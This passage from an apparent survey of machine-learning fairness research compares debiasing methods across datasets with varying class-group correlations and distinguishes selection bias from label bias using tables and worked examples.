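Linear erasers constrain only linear classifiers, so a neural network can recover some of the task signal that a linear classifier loses. On the radiographs, LEACE reduced the neural network's performance by 0.021, compared with 0.176 for the linear classifier. A nonlinear attacker can recover the group in the same way. Several methods are therefore designed to make the representation completely independent of the group, including Obliviator (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) and an eraser by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026).

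Making a representation completely independent of group does not avoid the conflict. He and colleagues extend their proof to this case, showing that when class and group are associated, a fully independent representation that is still useful for the task must reveal something about the group within a class. This matches the limit that Roh and colleagues derived for a classifier's predictions. Under the same association, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold exactly only if the TPR equals the false positive rate, as it does for a classifier that guesses. A perfect nonlinear eraser would therefore have to lose either the task signal or equalized odds as the ratio moved away from 0.5.

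Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi provide a test of strong nonlinear removal at several ratios. Their method, FaRM, trains a neural network to transform the representations so that members of the same group have as little in common as possible. It measures this by the number of bits needed to encode *n* vectors of *d* dimensions to a precision of ε:

R(Z, ε) = ½ log₂ det(I + (*d*/*n*ε²) ZZᵀ)

Vectors that are more spread out take more bits to encode. FaRM maximises the number of bits for each group separately, which makes the groups overlap. It also maximises the number for the whole dataset, which preserves other information. This version does not use the class labels. The table shows its results on tweets, with leakage measured by a neural network.

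| Ratio | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, FaRM | TPR gap, untreated | TPR gap, FaRM | Leakage, untreated | Leakage, FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 87.7 | 54.2 |
| 0.6 | 75.5 | 73.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 87.8 | 69.9 |
| 0.7 | 74.4 | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 87.3 | 69.0 |
| 0.8 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 87.4 | 52.1 |

FaRM reduced leakage almost to chance at both 0.5 and 0.8, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points at 0.5 and 8.4 points at 0.8. Leakage from the untreated representations was nearly constant, so the dialect was about equally easy to detect at every ratio. The larger drop at 0.8 therefore fits the theorem well, since removing the dialect information also removed more of the sentiment signal.

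FaRM can also use the class labels by adding the classifier's loss to its objective. This version was tested in a separate experiment on tweet sentiment with a fine-tuned BERT model. Before it was applied, a neural network predicting race from the model's representations beat a majority guess by 18.4 points of F-score; afterward, the margin was 0.2. Sentiment F-score fell from 76.9 to 73.2. The TPR gap stayed at 0.14, so removing nearly all the information about race did not make the classifier's errors more equal.

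## Repeating the test on images, tables and language models

In synthetic images, an experimenter can put any background colour behind any digit. Experimenters have less control over tweets, census records and language-model prompts. In tweets, for example, dialect varies with topic and writing habits.

### Coloured digits

Reddy and colleagues made CI-MNIST (Correlated and Imbalanced MNIST) from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier predicts whether a digit is even or odd, and the protected attribute is the background colour, blue or red. For each training set, they choose what share of even digits and what share of odd digits have a blue background. Shares of 10% and 90% give a stereotyping ratio of 0.9, while setting both to 10% makes blue rare but leaves colour and class unrelated. Every training set has 50,000 images, half of them even, and the test set always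 has equal numbers of images for each combination of class and colour.

They compared two networks trained without debiasing, one fully connected and one convolutional, with three debiasing methods. LAFTR is a form of adversarial training with four versions, each aimed at a different fairness criterion. CFAIR trains a separate adversary for each class and gives both classes equal weight in the loss. FFVAE is an autoencoder trained to store information about the group in one part of the representation and everything else in another. They trained about 3,000 models across this dataset and a second one. The published figures are the best that each method achieved on each measure, so an accuracy and a gap in the same row may come from different settings.

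#### When one colour is rare

The first experiment reduced the share of blue backgrounds equally in both classes. The TPR gap here is the average of the gaps for even and odd digits.

| Method | Accuracy on blue, 50% blue | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | TPR gap, 1% | TPR gap, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, fully connected | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Untreated, convolutional | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
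| LAFTR, demographic parity | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LAFTR, equal opportunity (even) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| LAFTR, equal opportunity (odd) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| LAFTR, equalized odds | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| CFAIR | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| FFVAE | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

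Accuracy on red backgrounds barely changed for any method. On blue backgrounds, the choice of network mattered as much as the choice of debiasing method. Without debiasing, the convolutional network was 23 points more accurate than the fully connected one at 1% blue, and it matched or beat every LAFTR version.

CFAIR's average TPR gap of 0.06 at 0.1% must combine the best result for even digits from one setting with the best result for odd digits from another. On a balanced test set, a model's demographic-parity gap is never larger than its average TPR gap. CFAIR's smallest demographic-parity gap at that level was 0.34, so no single setting could have produced an average TPR gap of 0.06.

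When the blue share is 0.1%, each class has only 25 blue images. To test whether the small number or the small share caused the errors, Reddy and colleagues kept the share at 0.1% and enlarged the training set by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. The convolutional network's accuracy on blue images went from 0.88 to 0.95, 0.82 and 0.82. The accuracy of the LAFTR version that targets equal opportunity for odd digits went from 0.89 to 0.83, 0.89 and 0.93. They conclude that imbalance is the main problem for the untreated network and scarcity the main problem for LAFTR. The evidence is weak because neither model's accuracy rises or falls steadily as the training set grows.

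#### When colour goes with class

The second experiment kept blue and red equally common overall and raised the stereotyping ratio.

| Method | Accuracy, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | TPR gap, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, fully connected | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Untreated, convolutional | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| LAFTR, demographic parity | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
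| LAFTR, equal opportunity (even) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| LAFTR, equal opportunity (odd) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| LAFTR, equalized odds | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| CFAIR | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| FFVAE | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

A classifier that used only colour would score 0.50 with a gap of 1, and FFVAE comes close to this at a ratio of 0.99. LAFTR helps at both skewed ratios, but its best version still has a gap of 0.66 at the 0.99 ratio.

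The two experiments separate the effect of correlation from the effect of scarcity, which a sweep with a constant dataset size usually confounds. When 1% of each class is blue, the two smallest cells are blue even digits and blue odd digits, with 250 images each. At a ratio of 0.99, the two smallest cells also have 250 images each, but they are blue even digits and red odd digits. The convolutional network's overall accuracy is 0.96 with 1% blue in both classes and 0.56 at the 0.99 ratio. LAFTR's is 0.95 to 0.96 and 0.64 to 0.67, respectively. Most of the accuracy loss on these images therefore comes from the correlation.

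The untreated networks also relied on colour more than the training odds justify. If digits followed the earlier illustration with normally distributed scores, a classifier with 95% accuracy on balanced data would have a gap of 0.15 at a ratio of 0.9 and 0.40 at 0.99. The fully connected network's gaps were 0.35 and 0.85. Colour fills the whole image and is easier to learn than a digit's shape, which probably explains the larger gaps. Dialect is a fainter signal, so these gap sizes should not be applied to text.

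The theorem on linear guarding suggests that LAFTR's equalized-odds version should beat its demographic-parity version at high ratios, but their results are nearly the same. One reason could be that LAFTR removed very little information about the background colour, since a new classifier could still predict the colour from its representations with at least 94% accuracy at both skewed ratios. Reddy and colleagues suspect that such methods reduce bias mainly by balancing the groups in the loss.

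#### A small box as a second attribute

CI-MNIST also has a grey box of 4 by 4 pixels at the top left or top right of each 32 by 32 image. In another pair of experiments, Reddy and colleagues balanced the colours and placed the box on the left for 90% of even digits and 10% of odd ones. They first set the debiasing methods to protect colour, then the box's position.

| Method | Accuracy, colour protected | TPR gap by colour | Accuracy, box protected | TPR gap by box |
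|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, fully connected | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Untreated, convolutional | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| LAFTR, equalized odds | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| CFAIR | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| FFVAE | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

A researcher who measured only the colour gap would conclude that most of these models were fair, although the box had lowered their accuracy by up to nine points. The same could happen with real data if a classifier learned an association with age while the researcher checked only gender.

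CFAIR nearly eliminated the gap for the box but barely reduced it for colour at the same ratio, leaving a gap of 0.33. FFVAE did much worse once it had labels for the box. Its objective rewards the encoder for recording the protected attribute, so the labels may have led it to store a detail it would otherwise have dropped. A method's rank in a sweep can therefore depend on how visible the protected attribute is, even at the same ratio.

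### Moving an age threshold in census data

The Adult dataset has 30,162 training records, and the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Reddy and colleagues kept all the records and changed which ages counted as the disadvantaged group.

| Ages in the group | Share of high earners | Share of other people | Phi | Size of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–43 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 7,336 |
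| 32–35 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1,708 |
| 71–74 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 208 |
| 38–59 | 66% | 33% | 0.29 | 5,480 |
| Under 30 | 6% | 36% | −0.29 | 908 |

Setting new age limits produces the desired table of counts, but unlike random sampling within cells, it also redefines the cells. People in their early seventies differ from people in their early thirties in working hours, family circumstances and many other inputs to the classifier. The comparison group changes too, because it contains everyone outside the chosen ages. When the chosen group is aged 38 to 59, the comparison group combines younger and older people.

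The test set has equal cells at every threshold, but it contains different people. For ages 71 to 74, each cell has 52 people, so the gap in true positive rate for one class has a standard error of about 0.09. The group's overall share of the training data also varies, from about 29% for people under 30 to 50% for ages 25 to 43.

Each entry below gives accuracy, then the TPR gap. CFAIR-EO is a version of CFAIR without equal class weights. The LAFTR column gives the range over LAFTR's four versions.

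| Ages in the group | Untreated | CFAIR | CFAIR-EO | FFVAE | LAFTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–43 | 0.78, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.02 | 0.72, 0.05 | 0.71–0.72, 0.04–0.05 |
| 32–35 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.02 | 0.73, 0.03 | 0.70, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.05–0.06 |
| 71–74 | 0.74, 0.13 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.74, 0.06 | 0.71, 0.13 | 0.66–0.67, 0.16 |
| 38–59 | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.80, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.01 | 0.70, 0.11 |
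| Under 30 | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.80, 0.04 | 0.75, 0.03 | 0.62, 0.19 | 0.65–0.66, 0.17–0.18 |

The last two groups have equally strong associations in opposite directions, but the untreated gap is 0.15 for one and 0.23 for the other. An underlying gap of 0.04 unrelated to the correlation could explain the difference, because it would add to the correlation's effect in one direction and offset it in the other. The change in who belongs to the group could explain it equally well, and the design provides no way to distinguish the two explanations.

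Reddy and colleagues report that correlation caused a large drop in accuracy and fairness for every model on both datasets. CFAIR is an exception on Adult, where its accuracy fell by two points and its gap rose by at most two. The ranking of the methods also changed between datasets. CFAIR did best on Adult but hardly improved on the untreated fully connected network on coloured digits. LAFTR did best on coloured digits, but on Adult it was five to eight points less accurate than the untreated network.

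Class balance explains part of CFAIR's lead. High earners make up 25% of the training data and 50% of the test set, so CFAIR's equal class weights should raise accuracy regardless of their effect on fairness. CFAIR-EO, which lacks those weights, was about as accurate as the untreated network when the groups were balanced.

Combining methods gave mixed results. Adding CFAIR's adversaries to FFVAE cut the gap for people under 30 from 0.19 to 0.03 and raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.70. Adding LAFTR's adversary removed the gap for the group aged 38 to 59, but accuracy was 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

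### Several associations at once

People belong to several groups at once, and a class can correlate with all of them. Shrestha and colleagues built Biased MNIST to test this. Each image is a grid of nine squares with a target digit in one of them. Seven features can correlate with the digit: its colour, its position, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each feature has ten possible values, one paired with each digit.

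In the main experiment, each feature takes the value associated with the digit in 70% of training images, which corresponds to a Cramér's V of 0.67. In the test set, the share is 10%, so the features carry no information about the digit. If the features vary independently for a given digit, only about two training images in 10,000 have no feature that matches the digit, so a method that learned mainly from such images would have very few examples.

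The table shows test accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score 10. Five methods need labels for the features they are meant to ignore. Shrestha and colleagues first gave these methods labels for one feature at a time, then for several at once.

| Method | One feature, average | One feature, range | Two features | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by cell | 30.1 | 19.4–40.9 | 16.1 | 44.0 |
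| Group DRO | 27.2 | 22.6–32.8 | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| RUBi | 38.9 | 24.0–49.5 | 27.9 | 10.0 |
| LNL | 40.6 | 34.3–44.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| IRMv1 | 38.7 | 37.5–40.9 | 34.3 | 21.8 |

The untreated network scored 42.0. Of two methods that use no feature labels, Learning From Failure scored 56.6 and spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, scored 41.3. Learning From Failure trains one network to exploit shortcuts and a second with more weight on the examples the first gets wrong, so it can respond to all seven features without labels for them. Colour still had a large effect on its accuracy, which was 82.6% when the digit's colour fitted the stereotype and 54.2% when it did not.

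Methods that received one label tended to fix that association and leave the others in place. The untreated network was 31 points more accurate on digits with the stereotypical background than on other digits. Reweighting by background colour cut this difference to 3 points, but the difference for the digit's own colour rose from 36 to 37.

Shrestha and colleagues say that every method with labels did worse than the untreated network, which is true on average, but their detailed results include exceptions. RUBi beat the untreated network with four of the seven features, and LNL, an adversarial method, did so with two. Reweighting beat it with all seven.

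Reweighting probably recovered because the cells became so small. Ten digits and seven features with ten values each give 100 million possible combinations. About two thirds of the training images differ from the stereotype on at least two features, and few of those combinations would occur more than once or twice. Most images would then get similar weights, as in ordinary training, while fully stereotypical images would count for much less.

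Tuning may also have contributed to the failures. Shrestha and colleagues found that scores depend heavily on tuning, but they chose each method's settings from a single run and kept them for all the other experiments. That run used the shape of the distracting objects as the labelled feature. Still, accuracy fell for every method as the share of images that fit each stereotype rose from 50% to 90%.

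The network's design affected which associations it learned. A plain convolutional network made little use of the digit's position, with differences of 2 to 9 points across methods. After Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the differences grew to between 11 and 26 points. A more capable network can therefore look less fair in a sweep because it can detect an attribute that a weaker one misses.

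The number of groups also affected group DRO's score in the test on questions about photographs. With two groups, the method scored 46.9%, compared with 44.8% without debiasing. With 115 groups, it scored 10.8%.

*BAdd* (2024) uses a different dataset with almost the same name, Biased-MNIST. In it, the class label is correlated only with background colour, at strengths from 0.99 to 0.999, and an extension adds foreground colour. Results on it are not comparable with those on the seven-feature dataset.

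### Language models

A classifier built on a language model learns from text at up to three stages: pretraining on a huge collection of documents, fine-tuning on labelled examples, and reading any examples in the prompt. An experimenter can resample the fine-tuning set as for any other classifier. The examples in a prompt can also serve as the training set, although they don't change the model's weights.

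*DecodingTrust* (2023), an early evaluation of GPT models, varies the correlation between label and group in the prompt. It turns records from the Adult dataset into prediction questions and puts 32 solved examples before each one. It measures the correlation in these examples by base rate parity, the difference between two groups in the share of positive labels. When the two classes are the same size and so are the two groups, a base rate parity of 0.5 corresponds to a stereotyping ratio of 0.75. The evaluation defines base rate parity separately for the test set, as a correlation sweep requires.

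A prompt with few examples allows only a few values of the ratio. With 32 examples split equally between the classes, a ratio of 0.75 puts 12, 4, 4 and 12 examples in the four combinations of class and group. With four examples split the same way, the only possible ratios are 0, 0.5 and 1. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) uses prompts of four examples and varies the groups' shares while keeping the labels balanced. When all four examples come from one group, the experiment tests under-representation, because a prompt with only one group cannot contain an association between group and label.

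*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) found that raising the proportion of positive examples for a group made the model select more people from that group, for all datasets and models tested. A trained classifier does the same when a group becomes more strongly associated with the positive class. However, the result covers only selection rates, so it does not show whether errors became less equal between groups.

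A balanced prompt does not bring the total association to zero, because the model has already learned associations from its pretraining text. Most of that text has no labels for the task or the group, so the experimenter cannot count or resample the combinations of label and group. Suppose that pretraining has shifted a model's log-odds of "high income" by 0.5 in favour of men. Balanced examples would leave that shift unchanged. Examples with the opposite association might cancel it for this task, but they would not remove what the model had learned.

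An experimenter should therefore run the model without examples and with balanced examples, and report how far the gap moves from each baseline. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), the TPR gap between women and men on Adult was 0.18 for a language model with no examples and 0.10 for a conventional classifier without debiasing. On a credit dataset the gaps were 0.19 and 0.01, but on COMPAS the language model had the smaller gap, at 0.15 compared with 0.22. These gaps do not measure pretraining associations alone, because one group's records can also be harder to classify.

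Fine-tuning experiments need the same two baselines. As in other sweeps, both fine-tuning and prompting experiments need several random draws. Prompting results can also vary with the order of the examples.

### When the data change naturally

When data come from a new source or a later year, more usually changes than the joint distribution of class and group. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 100,000 face images in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). At least three people labelled each image, and the majority label was used. The correlations between attributes such as age, gender and race also differ substantially between the styles.

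Six debiasing methods were trained to recognise elderly faces in three image styles and tested on a fourth, with results averaged over the four choices of test style. With gender as the protected attribute, accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 82.3%, and the demographic-parity gap from 0.125 to about 0.15. In a separate experiment that mixed all styles in both training and test data, five other methods had gaps of 0.071 to 0.092. With race as the protected attribute, the difference between the two experiments was smaller, with gaps of 0.143–0.155 on mixed styles and roughly 0.16–0.18 on a new style.

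The larger gaps on new styles fit the idea that a changed correlation does harm, but at least four other things changed as well. The images look different, so a network trained on photographs has to judge age from a pencil sketch. The shares of elderly people and of each gender also vary by style. The people depicted differ too, because the images come from different sources, from celebrity photographs to cartoon characters. And annotators may judge age or race less reliably in a cartoon than in a photograph. The two experiments also used different methods, and neither fairness comparison includes a classifier trained without debiasing, so the results do not show how much debiasing helped.

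High accuracy can be misleading here as well. In a test of generalisation to new styles, which included no fairness measures, group DRO recognised age with 88.2% accuracy but had an F-score of 3.8 out of 100. It must have missed nearly all the elderly faces, which would also keep its TPR gap for that class small.

Lin and colleagues define a correlation shift as any change in the joint distribution of class and protected attribute. By this definition, a style with more elderly faces than the others counts as a correlation shift even if age and gender are unrelated in every style. Reporting phi or Cramér's V for each style, along with the cell counts, would distinguish changes in association from changes in the number of examples in each class or group.

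Results on legal texts were more discouraging. *FairLex* (2022) tests adversarial removal, group DRO, IRM and V-REx (which penalises differences in loss between groups) on four legal datasets from four jurisdictions in five languages. These methods had improved results for the worst-off group in controlled experiments, but they failed on the legal data, and no method was best across datasets and groups. *FairLex* attributes the failure to group and label distributions that are imbalanced and change over time.

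In Han and colleagues' sweeps on Moji, adversarial training was stable with equal classes but not when 90% of tweets were happy, which is closer to the legal setting. This was a partial warning, because court cases can also change in subject, vocabulary and applicable law, so a case from a later year may not resemble earlier cases with the same outcome and group. Resampling class and group within one period would not reproduce those changes.

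Controlled sweeps can therefore predict behaviour on new data only to the extent that the new data differs in its joint distribution of class and group. Researchers could test this with the four styles of faces. They would resample the photographs so that each combination of class and group had the same share as in the sketches. They would then train one model on the original photographs and another on the resampled ones, and test both on unseen photographs. The difference in TPRs between the two models would be the effect of the joint distribution. Testing the second model on sketches would show how much further the TPRs moved because of everything else.

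## Telling skewed sampling apart from biased labels

Balancing a test set removes the association between class and group, but it does not correct wrong labels. In Moji, for example, the sentiment labels of training and test tweets come from emoji. If AAE writers used a crying emoji for laughter more often than SAE writers did, some happy AAE tweets would be labeled "sad", and balancing the test set would not correct those labels.

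Counting how many people in each group have each label can't distinguish skewed sampling from biased labels, because both can produce the same proportions. Suppose that 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and 30 in each group are qualified. One employer loses the records of 15 qualified men, 10 unqualified men and 25 qualified women. Another keeps all 100 records but labels 20 of the qualified women unqualified. In both datasets, half the people are women, and 60% of the men and 20% of the women are labeled qualified.

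| | Men labelled qualified | Men labelled unqualified | Women labelled qualified | Women labelled unqualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| After losing 50 records | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| After changing 20 labels | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of the data in either case | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 100% |

The lost records are a case of selection bias, and the changed labels are label bias. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of each. In the example of label bias, a health-care algorithm in the United States used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so the labels understated how ill Black patients were. In the example of selection bias, the Dutch tax administration trained a fraud model on data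 that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch ones, fraud by Dutch nationals would be missing from the data.

### What differs inside the cells

After the employer loses the records, the 20 women labelled unqualified really are unqualified. After the relabelling, 40 women carry that label and half of them are qualified. Favier and colleagues describe the difference with two formulas, which assume that the losses or errors depend only on the true label and the group. Label bias leaves the features *x* and groups *z* as they were and changes the share of positive labels to

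P_data(+ | x, z) = (1 − *f*) P(+ | x, z) + *g* P(− | x, z)

where *f* is the share of the group's positive labels that become negative, and *g* is the share of its negative labels that become positive. Selection bias multiplies the odds by a constant:

P_data(+ | x, z) / P_data(− | x, z) = δ × P(+ | x, z) / P(− | x, z)

Here δ is the chance of keeping a positive record divided by the chance of keeping a negative one. For the women in the example, *f* is 2/3, *g* is 0 and δ is (5/30)/(20/20) = 1/6.

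| True chance that a woman with this CV is qualified | Chance in the data after the losses | Chance in the data after the relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

After the losses, a classifier that knows each applicant's gender and accepts anyone it gives at least a 50% chance of being qualified would still accept women whose true chance is 86% or more. After the relabelling, it would accept no women. If CVs revealed qualifications perfectly, the losses would do no harm, but the relabelling would still exclude every woman.

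### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting the cells to count equally multiplies the odds for women by 4 (0.40/0.10) and the odds for men by 2/3 (0.20/0.30). The losses had already cut the women's odds to a sixth, so their overall factor is also 2/3 (4 × 1/6). Women and men with equally good CVs now get the same prediction.

Reweighting only partly corrects for the relabelling. Twenty training labels are still wrong, and a woman with a true chance of 99% gets a prediction of 66%, while a man with the same true chance gets 98.5%. Yes-or-no decisions are still equal, because both groups reach a prediction of 50% at the same true chance, 60%. The reweighted classifier accepts a woman when her chance in the data exceeds the average for women in the data, and random relabelling reduces both numbers by the same factor.

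This partial repair works only if the two groups are truly qualified at the same rate and the labeling errors fall at random on qualified women. An employer might instead raise the pass mark for women. If CVs revealed each applicant's score exactly, every woman's label would reflect the higher mark, and no reweighting of the training examples could restore the original one.

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested random errors of this kind. They dropped positive and negative examples of the disadvantaged group at 100 combinations of rates. Separately, they flipped between 0% and 90% of that group's positive labels. They trained on five datasets, four real and one synthetic, and left the test sets unchanged. Many fairness methods became much less fair as the bias grew, often less fair than plain logistic regression. Reweighting, adaptive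 reweighting and exponentiated gradient stayed stable under both kinds of bias. Exponentiated gradient randomises between classifiers to meet a fairness constraint. Sharma and colleagues also prove a bound on the reweighted classifier's loss, but only for missing data. Their proof assumes that the features within each cell keep their distribution, and wrong labels break that assumption.

### Scoring on wrong labels

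If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a harmful classifier can score better than a perfect one. Suppose again that CVs reveal qualifications perfectly, and compare two classifiers on the 100 applicants.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the changed labels | Accuracy on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for men, rejects every woman | 90% | 70% |
| Correct for everyone | 80% | 100% |

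Measured against the changed labels, the perfect classifier also appears unfair. It seems to misclassify half of the women labelled unqualified and none of the men, a TPR gap of 0.5 for that class. Weighting the four cells equally puts the perfect classifier ahead, at 87.5% to 75%, but still counts some of its correct predictions as errors.

Wrong labels can reverse the apparent direction of a model's errors. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) examines models that mark which pixels belong to an object, trained on annotations that systematically left out some of those pixels. Auditing the models against clean labels showed the opposite type of error from auditing them against the biased labels, and revealed the bias much more clearly. On face images, adversarial training and a fairness penalty helped little or not at all.

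### An experiment with a fair and a biased version of the same data

Few real datasets come with both correct and biased labels. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) therefore chose real data with little difference between groups, used it as the fair version and added bias to it. The two datasets came from a Portuguese school course and the Open University's online courses (OULAD). In both, they treated male students as the disadvantaged group.

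| Dataset | Students | Male | Pass rate | Male minus female pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | 40.9% | 84.6% | −5.7 points |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | 50% | 81.2% | 0 |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | 81.7% | 48.2% | −2.5 points |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | 11.6% | 48.7% | −2.6 points |

To create label bias, they lowered the disadvantaged group's scores before applying the pass mark:

*S*_biased = *S* − β*A* × scale + noise

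*A* is 1 for male students and 0 for female students, and the scale is half the range of scores. If grades ran from 0 to 20, a β of 0.3 would take three points off every boy's grade, so a boy with 12 would fail if the pass mark were 10. Unlike random flipping, this mostly changes the labels of boys just above the pass mark.

They also created selection bias in three ways. Random selection removes male students regardless of their results. Self-selection is more likely to remove male students with low scores, as when only the strongest members of a group apply for a job. Malicious selection removes male students who passed and female students who failed, which makes it the closest of the three to a correlation sweep. If all four combinations of gender and result started with equal numbers, removing 75% of these students would give a stereotyping ratio of 0.8.

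Legast and colleagues compared methods at bias levels from 0 to 0.9. They trained neural networks, decision trees and random forests on the biased data and scored each model on both versions of the test set, using ten-fold splits for label bias and five-fold splits for selection bias. Their main results come from the random forests, which were the most accurate and stable.

#### Damage without debiasing

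Label bias sharply reduced both accuracy and fairness on the fair test set. Random selection had almost no effect beyond shrinking the data. Self-selection and malicious selection did little harm on the large datasets until the bias became extreme, but they did more harm once Legast and colleagues removed the most informative features. This fits the job applicant example, where losing records matters only if the CVs leave room for doubt. Sentiment in Moji is hard to predict even on balanced data, which helps explain why skewed sampling does so much harm there.

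*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares randomly removing examples with randomly flipping labels. The table gives the gap in true positive rate (TPR) for the favourable class on test data without injected bias.

| Dataset and group | No injected bias | 80% of the group removed | 20% of its positive labels flipped | All of its positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
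| Crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

These results do not show that sampling is harmless in general, because random removal leaves the mix of labels within each group unchanged, whereas a correlation sweep changes it.

COMPAS is the exception for flipped labels. Its gap is small, but this is misleading because the flipped labels lower the TPR of both groups. This happens because ethnicity is hard to infer from the other columns (AUROC 0.69, compared with 0.93 for gender in Adult). Dialect is easy to infer from tweets, so wrong labels for AAE tweets would probably widen the gap, as in Adult.

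#### Which methods worked

Legast and colleagues tested eight methods that act before or after training. The verdicts below summarise accuracy and fairness on the fair test set and exclude the most extreme bias levels.

| Method | What it does | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Weights records so that label and group are unrelated | Helped | Close to fair baseline | Close to fair baseline |
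| Massaging | Changes borderline training labels until both groups have the same pass rate | Helped | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Unawareness | Deletes the group column | Helped | Close to fair baseline | Close to fair baseline |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | Changes some predictions at random to equalise error rates | No help or harm | No help or harm | No help or harm |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Gives some people their group's average prediction | No help or harm | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
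| Reject option, demographic parity | Changes uncertain predictions to equalise pass rates | Close to fair baseline | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | Changes uncertain predictions to equalise TPRs | Mixed | Mixed | Added unfairness |
| Reject option, average odds | Changes uncertain predictions to equalise average error rates | Mixed | Mixed | No help or harm |

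("No help or harm" means that the effect was mostly neutral or negative.)

Massaging suits label bias because it changes biased labels back. Under selection bias the labels are already right, so changing them introduces the kind of error massaging is meant to remove. Self-selection makes this worse because the remaining male students are unusually strong and already pass more often than female students, yet massaging can only change male students' labels to pass and female students' labels to fail.

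Unawareness, which means deleting the group column, did well because gender had little to do with results in the fair data. Legast and colleagues expect it to do worse when other features reveal the group. It can't be applied to tweets, which have no group column.

Reweighting worked less well for label bias, which fits the earlier calculation, since a penalty on scores does not spread errors at random. Its strong result for selection bias conflicts with a 2019 study, described below, in which reweighting overcorrected. The results may differ because that study combined selection bias with label bias, while Legast and colleagues added one at a time.

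Methods often ranked in the opposite order on the biased and fair test sets. Under label bias on OULADstem, the reject-option methods for demographic parity and equal opportunity did best on the fair test set but looked poor on the biased one. Massaging, unawareness and equalized-odds post-processing looked good on the biased labels but lost much accuracy on the fair ones. The demographic-parity gap was the same on both test sets because it depends only on predictions. Selection bias distorted all the measures, but less than label bias distorted accuracy and equalized odds.

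### The trade-off between fairness and accuracy

On the fair test set, Legast and colleagues found that several methods improved both fairness and accuracy, with no sign of the trade-off between the two that many fairness studies report. The job applicant example shows why, since replacing the classifier that rejects every woman with the perfect one lowers accuracy by ten points on the changed labels but raises it by 30 points on the original ones.

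Wick, Panda and Tristan argue in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that if qualification does not depend on group, a classifier that selects the groups at different rates must be wrong about at least one of them, so fairness and accuracy can both improve. They tested this on fully simulated data and on COMPAS, where they took the recorded labels as correct, sampled the test data so that both groups had the same rate of positive labels, and simulated biased labels. The fairer classifiers sometimes had lower F-scores than ordinarily trained ones when scored on the biased labels, but outperformed them on the unbiased labels, by a margin that grew with the label bias.

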